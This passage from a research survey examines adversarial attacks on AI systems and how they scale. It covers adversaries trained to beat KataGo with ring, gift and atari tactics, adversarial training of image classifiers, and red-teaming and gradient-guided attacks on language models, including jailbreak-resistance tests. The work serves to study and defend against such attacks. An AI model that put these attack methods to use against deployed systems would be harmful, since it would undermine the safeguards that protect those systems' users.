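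The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, and it learned what they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one in return. But that capture would recreate an earlier board position, which a rule of Go forbids, so a group of the adversary's stones that was effectively dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake although it trained under the rule and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The gift adversary, trained with 6% of the victim's training compute, won 91% of games at 512 visits. After KataGo's developers added positions from these games to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games.

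### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adding a few ring positions to millions of ordinary games is arguably a weak defence, so Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough one. Starting from the June 2022 network, they trained KataGo against the original adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would still play ordinary Go well.

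Each defence worked against the attack it was trained on. With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the previous round's adversary, and it usually beat those from all earlier rounds too. It rarely reached 100%, which is odd for a superhuman program playing an opponent with such a poor strategy. The final network was also weaker at ordinary play than the June 2022 network it had started from. It lost 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits, though it remained far stronger than any human.

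The ninth adversary, trained after the last defensive round, beat the final network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. As with the other defence, the introduction gives a higher figure, 90%, without stating the number of visits. All nine adversaries used rings, but varied the ring's size, its position and the shape of the group inside it. A human who could handle one version could handle them all, but KataGo's training on some versions did not carry over smoothly to the next.

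An attacker would not normally have the defender's whole sequence of networks to practise on, so Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against only the final network. It started from the same early version that had led to the gift attack, and it found another ring attack. A stone is in atari when the opponent can capture it on the next move, and this adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari. It also gets KataGo to build part of the ring from bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by a one-point gap. It is normally unbreakable, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points between the pairs, the owner plays at the other. Late in the game the adversary threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects it, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures everything. KataGo could have avoided this by capturing any of the stones in atari.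 The atari attack won 81% of games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues put the ninth adversary's training compute at 26% of the victim's and the atari adversary's at 5%. However, the victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes the 21,681 used to train the original KataGo. The hardening alone took about 6,600 GPU-days, including the training of the adversaries the victim trained against. The atari adversary's 1,401 GPU-days are about 21% of that, and the ninth adversary's 7,337 slightly exceed it. Most of those 7,337 went into the same earlier adversaries that the defender had trained, though, and the final round of attack took only 1,005.

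The intermediate rounds show how easily a defence can look better than it is. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly whenever KataGo used 16 visits or more, but the ninth adversary beat those same earlier networks, even at 4,096 visits. The failed adversaries had probably got stuck refining a mediocre version of the attack. Someone who stopped testing after round eight might have wrongly concluded that the program was becoming robust.

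### Replacing the convolutional network

Both of those defences kept the convolutional design that Wu had partly blamed for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained the new program from scratch by self-play. Training took 563 GPU-days. With 65,536 visits, the program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

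The transformer was not trained on ring positions, so its results show the effect of the change of design alone. The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and found it the easiest of the new programs to beat.

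In this case, training the attacker took more than four times as much compute as training the victim, counting the original adversary. The further training alone took 73% as much. These ratios are high mostly because the transformer had so little training, about a fortieth of what the June 2022 KataGo had received. The experiment doesn't show how much compute it would take to attack a transformer trained on KataGo's scale.

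Tseng and colleagues tested the 16-layer transformer on smaller boards, where rings are shorter, to see whether it was too shallow to follow a ring around a large board. It was still highly vulnerable on a 13 by 13 board. They also constructed an 11 by 11 position in which White had a ring but Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%. More search corrected the error, and with 2,048 visits the transformer gave White only a 6.5% chance even with the ring intact. They concluded that slightly more depth would not solve the problem, though they did not rule out that a much deeper transformer might.

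### Search as a defence

A Go program can also scale up while it plays, by using more visits. Search is an appealing defence because a program that searches far enough ahead will find the capture, whatever its network estimates.

The table gives the win rates that Tseng and colleagues report at stated numbers of visits, including some from Wang and colleagues. The adversaries always used 600 visits. The last column gives the total compute that went into each adversary, including its earlier versions.

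| Program attacked | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 KataGo | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022 KataGo | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 KataGo | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 KataGo | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 KataGo | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
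| December 2023 KataGo | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 KataGo | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 KataGo | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
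| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

More visits reduced the adversary's win rate in every pair, but by very different amounts. Against the undefended KataGo, multiplying the visits by about 2,400 only reduced the rate from 97% to 72%. The lower figure comes from 50 games, so it could easily be off by ten points, but KataGo was clearly still losing most of the time. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The atari attack almost stopped working when the visits rose eightfold, and the gift attack's win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

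The adversaries used slightly more visits than their opponents in the 512-visit games, but three of them also won games with much less search. Tseng and colleagues tested the gift attack, the atari attack and one other that also fails at high visits. Against an opponent using 512 visits, these adversaries won between 13% and 29% of games with no search, and between 55% and 91% with 64 visits.

Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks suggest why some work better than others against deeper search. In the gift attack, KataGo's bad move comes only a few moves before the damage, so a slightly deeper search finds the refutation. In a ring attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, and the attacker can delay the capture further beyond the search's reach. Pelrine carried out the gift attack against KataGo with one visit but failed at 256 and 512, whereas his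 version of the large-ring attack beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. The delay before the capture can't be the whole explanation, though, because the atari attack also uses a ring.

Extra visits help KataGo against any opponent, so a fall in an adversary's win rate doesn't by itself show that search is an efficient defence. Tseng and colleagues therefore measured how quickly each program's results improved with more visits when it played a copy of itself whose visits were fixed. Against the gift and atari attacks, extra search helped about as much as one would hope. But the strongest cyclic adversaries kept winning even when a program had more than enough visits to beat its copy, so search, too, improved robustness less than strength.

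More search can also increase the compute needed to develop an attack. Training the atari adversary to work against four times as many visits took slightly more than four times the compute, largely because the frozen KataGo has to use those visits in every training game. The adversary's win rate passed 60% against 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, but by 1,401 GPU-days its progress had stalled at 4% against 4,096 visits. This limited evidence suggests that the attacker's training compute rises about as fast as the defender's search. However, the defender needs the extra compute for every move of every game, while the attacker only has to train once.

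The attacker doesn't always have to train against the level of search it wants to beat. The ninth-round adversary never faced more than 512 visits in training, yet it won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits. Tseng and colleagues note that the stalled atari adversary might have made a similar jump with more training, so its 4% win rate doesn't prove that the final network is safe from such attacks at 4,096 visits.

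### Strength and size on their own

KataGo's successive networks are a poor test of the effect of strength alone. The 2023 and 2024 networks had more training than the 2022 network, but they also had different designs and had trained on ring positions. The transformer gives a cleaner comparison because it had not trained on such positions, and Tseng and colleagues saved versions of it during training. They did the same for a small convolutional network trained in a similar way. In both, vulnerability to the ring attack appeared early in training and showed no sign of declining. The stronger versions lost more often to the original adversary.

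This result probably overstates how much more exploitable Go programs become as they get stronger. The original adversary had learned to beat a very strong KataGo, so it may do better against strong programs because they resemble the one it trained on. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that an adversary that beat the June 2022 network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a still earlier version. An adversary trained on that earliest version did badly against the later two. A fair test would train a new adversary against each version and compare how much training each adversary needed, which neither team did.

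No published Go study appears to have varied only the size of the network. Tseng and colleagues enlarged the transformer during training from 4 to 8 to 16 layers, and from about 8 million to 29 million parameters. Vulnerability dropped at each switch because the larger network started with random weights, but it quickly returned. Each larger network also had more and better games to learn from. In May 2024, KataGo released larger networks, with 28 blocks of layers instead of 18, but Tseng and colleagues left them out because running them would have meant reworking their software.

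Strength must eventually protect a program, since an opponent cannot exploit perfect play. Small boards may show what happens as a program nears that limit. Wu considers Go on an 8 by 8 board tentatively solved, meaning that KataGo has found most of the best opening lines. The adversaries won some games on boards of that size, but only by playing ordinary Go with a scoring allowance that favoured them. The gift attack and the ninth-round cyclic attack began to work at 11 by 11, the original cyclic attack at 12 by 12 and the atari attack at 15 by 15. The adversaries had trained mostly on full-sized boards, so an attacker who concentrated on small ones might do better. On the full board, KataGo is far stronger than any human but still a long way from perfect play.

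### Defences that remain untested

No later adversary matched the original's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, and Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more compute against a defended KataGo than against an undefended one. They thought it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting the program could require too much compute to be practical. The defences therefore made KataGo somewhat more robust by the second standard set out earlier, which is whether an attacker needs more compute to reach a given success rate.

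Defending against a known attack also takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train KataGo to withstand the latest adversary and 5,114 GPU-days to train new adversaries, about eighteen times as much. Developers who could generate varied attacks with less compute might be able to train against so many that few remained to be found. This would require KataGo to learn something general about rings, which it did not do in nine rounds of training.

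Neither team tested training methods designed to avoid the narrowness of self-play. One approach trains a population of programs with different strategies, so that each meets opponents unlike itself. Another aims for an equilibrium, a strategy that does as well as possible against the opponent best able to beat it. Programs using equilibrium methods have beaten professional poker players, and DeepNash used one to master Stratego, which has vastly more possible games than Go. A developer could also let the program keep learning during deployment, so that the attacker would no longer have the fixed opponent it needs. Until someone tries these methods in Go, the experiments are mainly evidence against self-play with modest repairs, and they do not show that a robust Go program is impossible.

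### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. In the forum thread *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, De Groot pointed to a network with 40 blocks and 768 channels, even larger than the 2024 design. KataGo's developers have also adopted transformers. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the online Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Tseng and colleagues' earlier transformer was weaker than a convolutional network given the same compute.

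Fewer misreadings might also help against rings, but AI Sensei gives no results for rings, and nobody appears to have published a win rate for an adversary retrained against any of these newer networks. The closest evidence is for ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, the paper that introduced it, identifies circular groups as a pattern that most programs of KataGo's type misjudge. According to Tseng and colleagues, ResTNet handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. Those positions were fixed, so the result is limited evidence of how ResTNet would perform against an adversary trained to beat it.

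A human has beaten KataGo more recently without using a known exploit. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match in Seoul and won the next two, the last by eleven and a half points (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. In the second game he chose a long, complicated opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up.

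Shin was protecting a lead by playing well, so the match measured the gap in strength between KataGo and the best human, under conditions that favoured the human. It didn't test whether the ring attack still works. When Pelrine used that attack against a KataGo bot, he won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap.

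## What adversarial training buys in image recognition as compute grows

Researchers have to train a new adversary against each Go program to measure how exploitable it is, so the Go studies have only a handful of data points. Image researchers can run the same standard attack on hundreds of classifiers, which has let them fit curves relating robustness to model size, data and compute.

### Accuracy without defensive training

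Most of these curves come from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks classifiers by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 and uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For comparison, the leaderboard includes one classifier that had only ordinary training. It correctly labels 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

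Larger models cope better with milder disturbances. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet photographs in six ways and measured how often each attack made a model mislabel a photograph it had previously labelled correctly. Averaged across the six attacks, this success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data.

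These two figures overlap, because the larger models had usually trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in size went with an improvement of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data with only 0.5. The models also differed in design and in how carefully their makers had selected the training images. DINOv2, a family of four models trained on the same 142 million selected images, gives a cleaner comparison. The larger DINOv2 models did better, and the largest had the lowest attack success rate of all 36 models, at 10.3%.

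But none of the six alterations was optimised to do the most harm to a particular model. They included random shifts of hue and brightness, semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the image, natural corruptions and artistic renditions. The tests were black-box, and Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work. They therefore showed that bigger models handle unusual images better, which is a much weaker result than showing that they withstand an adaptive attack.

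Fine-tuning ResNet-50, an older network, on photographs covered with geometric patterns is a form of adversarial training. Afterwards the network could cope with patterns of new shapes, sizes and orientations, but not with patterns in new colours. KataGo's training on ring positions had a similar limit.

### From 44% to 74%

Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 far above zero. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% on RobustBench. The best results reached 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in 2020 and 71.07% in 2023. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, which was still the record in April 2026. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, the best RobustBench result at that time was 42.66%.

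A later entry, which added an operation called MeanSparse to Bartoldson's network, scored an apparent record of 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under an attack adapted to it. RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and ranks entries by the best known robust accuracy after both.

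Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose along with robustness. Mądry's network labels 87.14% of them correctly and the record holder labels 93.68%, about one point less than the ordinary classifier on the list. FAR.AI's "robustness tax" has therefore shrunk on this test, although the best ordinary classifiers now label nearly every picture correctly.

### What ten times the compute adds

Much of that progress came from better methods and more data, so the record alone doesn't show what compute contributed. To find out, Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network, the loss function, the number of attack steps in each round of training and the length of training, and they gave some models a million extra synthetic images. The most expensive runs used about a hundred times as much compute as the cheapest. Debenedetti and colleagues divided this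 range into 19 intervals, took the best model from each, and fitted a power law:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

The constant *C* sets the overall level. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies robust accuracy by only $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, which would raise a classifier from 70% to about 71.6%. Getting from 70% to 90% means multiplying accuracy by 1.286, so compute would have to grow by a factor of $1.286^{100}$, or about 80 billion.

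That last figure is much less certain than it looks, because Debenedetti and colleagues give the exponent to only two decimal places. The unrounded value could be between 0.005 and 0.015. Reaching 90% accuracy would take about 20 million times the compute if the exponent is 0.015, and about $7 \times 10^{21}$ times if it is 0.005. The estimated gain from a single tenfold increase in compute varies less, from 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points when accuracy starts at 70%. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually predict an accuracy above 100%.

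The experiments had other limits. The best of the 320 models reached only 60.14%. Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92% when they reproduced a published method that had scored 63.58%, and they could not explain the gap. They also trained each configuration only once, so they could not tell how much of the variation was chance. Models trained with the extra synthetic images improved much faster as compute grew than models trained without them, which suggests that a shortage of data was holding the others back.

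### A formula with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues looked at data directly. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures, which came from generators of varying quality. One of the formulas they fitted was

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

*L* is the loss on the test pictures, counting both attacked and unaltered versions. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training pictures. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and it shrinks as *N* grows. The second is the loss from having too few training pictures, and it shrinks as *D* grows. *E′* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many training pictures. The fitted values are *A* = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. With these exponents, making the network or the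 dataset ten times larger cuts the corresponding term by a little over 40%.

*B′* and *E′* depend on how good the synthetic pictures are:

$$B' = 9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28} \qquad\qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

*F* is the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones. Zero is perfect, and the best generator in the study scored 1.65. Worse pictures raise *E′*, so the loss levels off at a higher value. They also lower *B′*, so adding more of them helps less. A second fit converts the loss *L* into robust accuracy, which is roughly 1.2575 − 0.7496 × *L*.

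The record-holding network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million pictures, some of them repeats. With *F* at 1.65, the formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to a loss of 0.695, which converts to an accuracy of 73.7%, almost exactly the measured score. The match is partly luck, because the formula predicts accuracy against an attack that uses less compute than AutoAttack and usually gives scores about a point higher.

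The term that scale cannot reduce is by far the largest. If a developer spent ten times as much compute and divided it evenly between a larger network and more pictures, each would grow about 3.2-fold. The first two terms would shrink by about a quarter, and accuracy would rise by 2.4 points. The next tenfold increase would add only 1.8 points. With pictures of this quality, accuracy would never exceed about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict a plateau near 90%, but that requires an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic pictures, which no generator yet produces.

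Even with perfect pictures, they estimate that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. They count about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations for the record holder, so the increase would be roughly 700-million-fold. Debenedetti's exponent gives an increase of about 500-million-fold for a rise from 73.7% to 90%. Their agreement is not good evidence for either figure, because rounding alone could put the second anywhere from under a million to more than $10^{17}$.

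The extrapolation also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law, with no term like *E′*, to their best runs. For $10^{25}$ operations and pictures of about today's best quality, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50, which converts to an accuracy of 88%. The formula above predicts a loss of 0.61, or 80% accuracy. Both fit the existing experiments reasonably well, and no experiment has used close to the amounts of compute at which they disagree.

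Where the formulas agree, they have already proved useful for planning training runs. All of them implied that the previous record holder was too large for the number of pictures it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network less than a third of its size on more pictures, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

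A plateau at 90% might mean that neural networks have a lasting weakness, or that part of the test is impossible. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and stated how confident they were. The language model GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

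The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly. If they had also correctly labelled the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average over the whole test would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

An attacked picture counted as valid if two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, still chose the original label. By this rule 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the whole test. Some had become too unclear to identify. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. One picture of a horse, for example, had come to look like a dog.

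This happens because the network is fairly robust. An ordinary classifier changes its answer in response to noise that people can't see. A network that has learned to ignore such noise is harder to fool unless the attack also changes features that people rely on. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacked pictures fool people more often when they were designed to fool a robust network. The share of invalid pictures may therefore grow as classifiers improve, which would make further progress look slower than it is. The attacks used during training can also produce invalid pictures, and the network then learns from wrong labels.

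Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. Both rise by about six points, so people stay about 17 points ahead. Invalid pictures help explain why nobody could score 100%, but not why the network does worse than people.

The study had only three participants, all members of the research team. They got more than a tenth of the unaltered pictures wrong, so some of their errors came from the poor quality of the tiny photographs. The attacker had designed the pictures to fool the network, so the 90.46% figure doesn't measure how well people would do on pictures designed to fool people.

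### Training on a billion photographs

The most encouraging results come from ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and cover a thousand classes. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Adding layers to a 152-layer network barely improved its ordinary accuracy, but its robustness kept rising up to 638 layers. Training only on adversarially altered photographs, rather than mixing in unaltered ones, also raised accuracy under attack from 20.9% to 39.2%.

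Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), who are not the team that attacked KataGo, went much further in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their method, AdvXL, reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by splitting it into two stages. The network first trains for a long time on shrunken photographs, mostly with a one-step attack, and then briefly on full-sized photographs with a three-step attack. In their tests, using a three-step attack in the first stage as well doubled the computation and made the network no more robust.

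The table gives the results of the paper's main experiments, in which the attacker took 20 steps and could change each pixel by up to 4/255. All the networks are vision transformers, and compute is shown relative to the first row.

| Network | Collection used for training | Compute | Accuracy before attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet, 1.3 million photographs | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
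| Large | ImageNet | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million photographs | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | 13 million, longer training | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | 13 million, longer training | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large | 400 million | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The largest AdvXL network had about 1 billion parameters and trained on more than 5 billion examples, with each photograph used about four times. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network, and used about 12 times as much compute. It was also more robust to changes it had not trained against. On a test that limits the combined size of all the changes instead of the change to each pixel, it scored 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network with similar training.

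Fitting the same kind of power law to that improvement, from 59.6% to 71.0% for 12 times the compute, gives an exponent of about 0.07, compared with the 0.01 that Debenedetti and colleagues found. Part of the difference is that AdvXL uses methods that reduce the compute needed for training. Wang and colleagues estimate that the same training without these methods would have taken about 250 times the compute of the earlier network, which would lower the exponent to about 0.03.

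The amount of training data explains much of the rest. In the table, replacing the Large network with the Huge one more than tripled the compute but added only 0.2 points when both trained on ImageNet alone. When both trained on the collection of 13 million photographs, it added 2.2 points. Debenedetti's models had at most about a million pictures to learn from, so their exponent mostly describes what compute achieves when data is scarce, a case in which the two studies agree.

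The ImageNet networks also had more room to improve on unaltered photographs, and that improvement raises robust accuracy too. Between the first and last rows of the table, accuracy before the attack rose by ten points, and the attack success rate fell from 28% to 18%. If the success rate had stayed at 28%, robust accuracy would still have risen from 52.5% to about 60%, so nearly half of the gain came from better ordinary recognition. On CIFAR-10, the best robust networks already label more than 93% of unaltered pictures correctly, which leaves little room for further gains of this kind.

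The ImageNet tests also capped the attacker at 4/255, half the change per pixel allowed in the CIFAR-10 tests, so 71% on ImageNet and 74% on CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation in their largest runs, but they did not fit a scaling law, and robust accuracy on ImageNet may still plateau at larger scale. In October 2025, Wu, Huang and colleagues reported 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, half a point higher, and credited synthetic data and larger models.

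### Why robust classifiers need so much data

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) proved that learning to be robust can take exponentially more data than learning to be accurate. They constructed a problem in which each example is a list of numbers. The last number is tiny, and its sign always gives the right label. Each of the other numbers is +1 or −1, and together they also determine the label, but only through an arbitrary table with a separate entry for every combination.

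An ordinary learner can read the last number and never make a mistake. An attacker can erase that number with a tiny change, so a robust learner has to learn the table. With 20 of the larger numbers, the table has about a million entries, and with 40 it has about a trillion. Each training example reveals only one entry. Prach and Lampert showed that a learner that has seen at most one entry in 64 does, on average, hardly better than guessing under attack. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but the learner doesn't have enough data to find it.

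Real photographs have some of the same structure in a less extreme form. Prach and Lampert took the CIFAR-10 pictures and removed the 512 directions in which they vary most, which left only about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still labelled about 85% of the pictures correctly from what remained. Much of the information that ordinary classifiers can use is therefore so faint that small changes can wipe it out.

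They also tested the effect of data directly, using networks whose robustness can be proved. Each time they doubled the number of training pictures, certified accuracy rose by about five points. The attacker was limited to much smaller changes than in the RobustBench tests, so these gains can't be compared with the earlier ones. Extra compute on the same pictures helped much less, and the benefit levelled off. The networks could already fit their training pictures robustly, so lack of capacity wasn't the problem. Zimmerli and colleagues had found that model size mattered far more than data, but they were mostly testing milder changes on models without adversarial training.

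Some of the benefit of extra data may come from a flaw in the test. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that many synthetic training pictures closely resemble pictures in the test set, and that the extra data helps most on the test pictures with the closest matches. Training on as little as 1% of the synthetic pictures, chosen for their similarity, could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. If so, the CIFAR-10 records overstate how well these networks would withstand attacks on new pictures, and the curves fitted to those scores may also be too optimistic.

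### What an attack costs

All these studies hold the attacker's effort fixed and measure how often the attack succeeds. Scaling up adversarial training clearly helps by that standard, which is the weakest of the three set out earlier. None of the studies measured how fast the compute needed for an attack rises with the compute used for training, but the operation counts from Bartoldson and colleagues allow a rough estimate.

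Each step of a typical attack takes about as much computation as running the network twice. A 40-step attack on one picture therefore takes about 80 runs, or roughly $9 \times 10^{12}$ operations for the record-holding network. Training that network took about 170 million times as much computation. Attacks fail on almost four in five of the pictures the network labels correctly, so an attacker who will settle for any mislabeled picture would need to try about five on average.

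Larger networks take more compute to attack because every step of an attack has to run the network. When training compute is used most efficiently, the network and the dataset grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in training compute makes the network ten times larger and each attack takes about ten times more compute. On a logarithmic plot of attack compute against training compute, the slope is about 0.5. The falling success rate makes the slope a little steeper, since the attacker needs more attempts, but with gains of two or three points for each tenfold increase in training compute, it stays well below one. However, the developer trains the network only once, while the attacker has to spend compute on every picture.

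## What model size and adversarial training buy in language models

Howe and colleagues measured how fast the compute needed to attack a language model rises with the compute used to train it. Nobody has directly measured this for image classifiers. They also tested how much size helps language models without adversarial training. Earlier studies of this question had mixed results.

### Early evidence

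Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the first tests, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They had people try to provoke harmful replies from models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. At each size they tested four kinds of model. The first was a plain language model, and the second had a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third used rejection sampling, generating several replies and returning those that scored best. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies people prefer.

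Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other three kinds of model showed no trend with size. Size therefore seemed to help only when combined with RLHF, though three sizes are few to base a trend on.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues asked whether safety tests measure anything other than general capability. Scores on older robustness tests, which make small changes to texts or images, mostly correlated with capability. For example, the correlation was 61.7% for one set of ordinary language tasks, and it was not meaningfully weaker on attacked versions of the texts. Some newer tests did measure something distinct from capability and pretraining compute, and jailbreak tests gave different results from the older robustness tests. Zaremba and colleagues cite this study when they say that more pretraining went with less resistance to jailbreaks.

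### Models that differ only in size

Comparing unrelated models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of different data and safety training. In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) largely avoided this problem by using Pythia, a family of research models all trained in the same way on the same 300 billion tokens. The versions they used ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a factor of about 1,500. The final version of the study, published in 2025, added models from Alibaba's more recent Qwen2.5 family, with up to 14 billion parameters.

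The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer with one that chooses between two labels, then trained it on one of six tasks. In Spam, the model classifies emails as spam or not, and in IMDB, it classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In Helpful and Harmless, it compares two chatbot conversations and picks the more helpful or the more harmless one, respectively. In PasswordMatch, it checks whether two passwords are identical, and in WordLength, it picks the longer of two words. For the last two tasks, the right answer is certain and no attack can change it. For the others, the researchers checked a sample of attacked texts by hand.

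A seventh task used Qwen2.5 models that write free text, and tested whether they refused harmful requests.

The three types of attack were a random baseline, a gradient-guided search that needs access to the model's weights, and a faster but weaker beam search.

### Size without defensive training

Whether larger undefended classifiers were harder to attack depended heavily on the task. On IMDB, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, the attack success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On WordLength, size did not help.

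Even the good result on IMDB depends on the strength of the attack. Large models took more effort to break, but when Howe and colleagues let the attack run longer, it succeeded nearly every time. So for each task they had to choose an attack strength at which success rates differed between model sizes.

Chance also had a large effect on robustness. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's researchers took several copies of the same model, saved during the last 3% of its pretraining, and turned each into a classifier. The copies differed so much in robustness that the choice of copy, or of the random numbers used in training, could matter more than doubling the model's size and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. The researchers' explanation is that training can reach many different solutions that work equally well on ordinary text. Only some of these also work on attacked text,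 and ordinary training does not favor them.

Refusal was the exception, with Qwen2.5 models resisting attacks better at each step up in size. Howe and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which these models had already received and the classifiers had not. Their explanation agrees with what Ganguli and colleagues found for RLHF. But the larger models also refused more reliably before any attack, so their scores under attack partly reflect a better starting point.

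Attack compute had a much more regular effect than size. If *ρ* is the attack success rate and *κ* the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of success, and *b* sets the starting level. The slope *a* measures how much extra compute helps the attacker, since ten times the compute multiplies the odds by $10^a$. If *a* were 0.5, for example, an attacker who succeeded 10% of the time would succeed about 26% of the time with ten times the compute.

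Under the gradient-guided attack, the slope *a* was generally smaller for larger models on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, so extra compute helped the attacker less. Size made little difference on PasswordMatch and WordLength. Even this advantage of size depends on the attack, since larger models had steeper slopes on Spam in both model families under the beam search.

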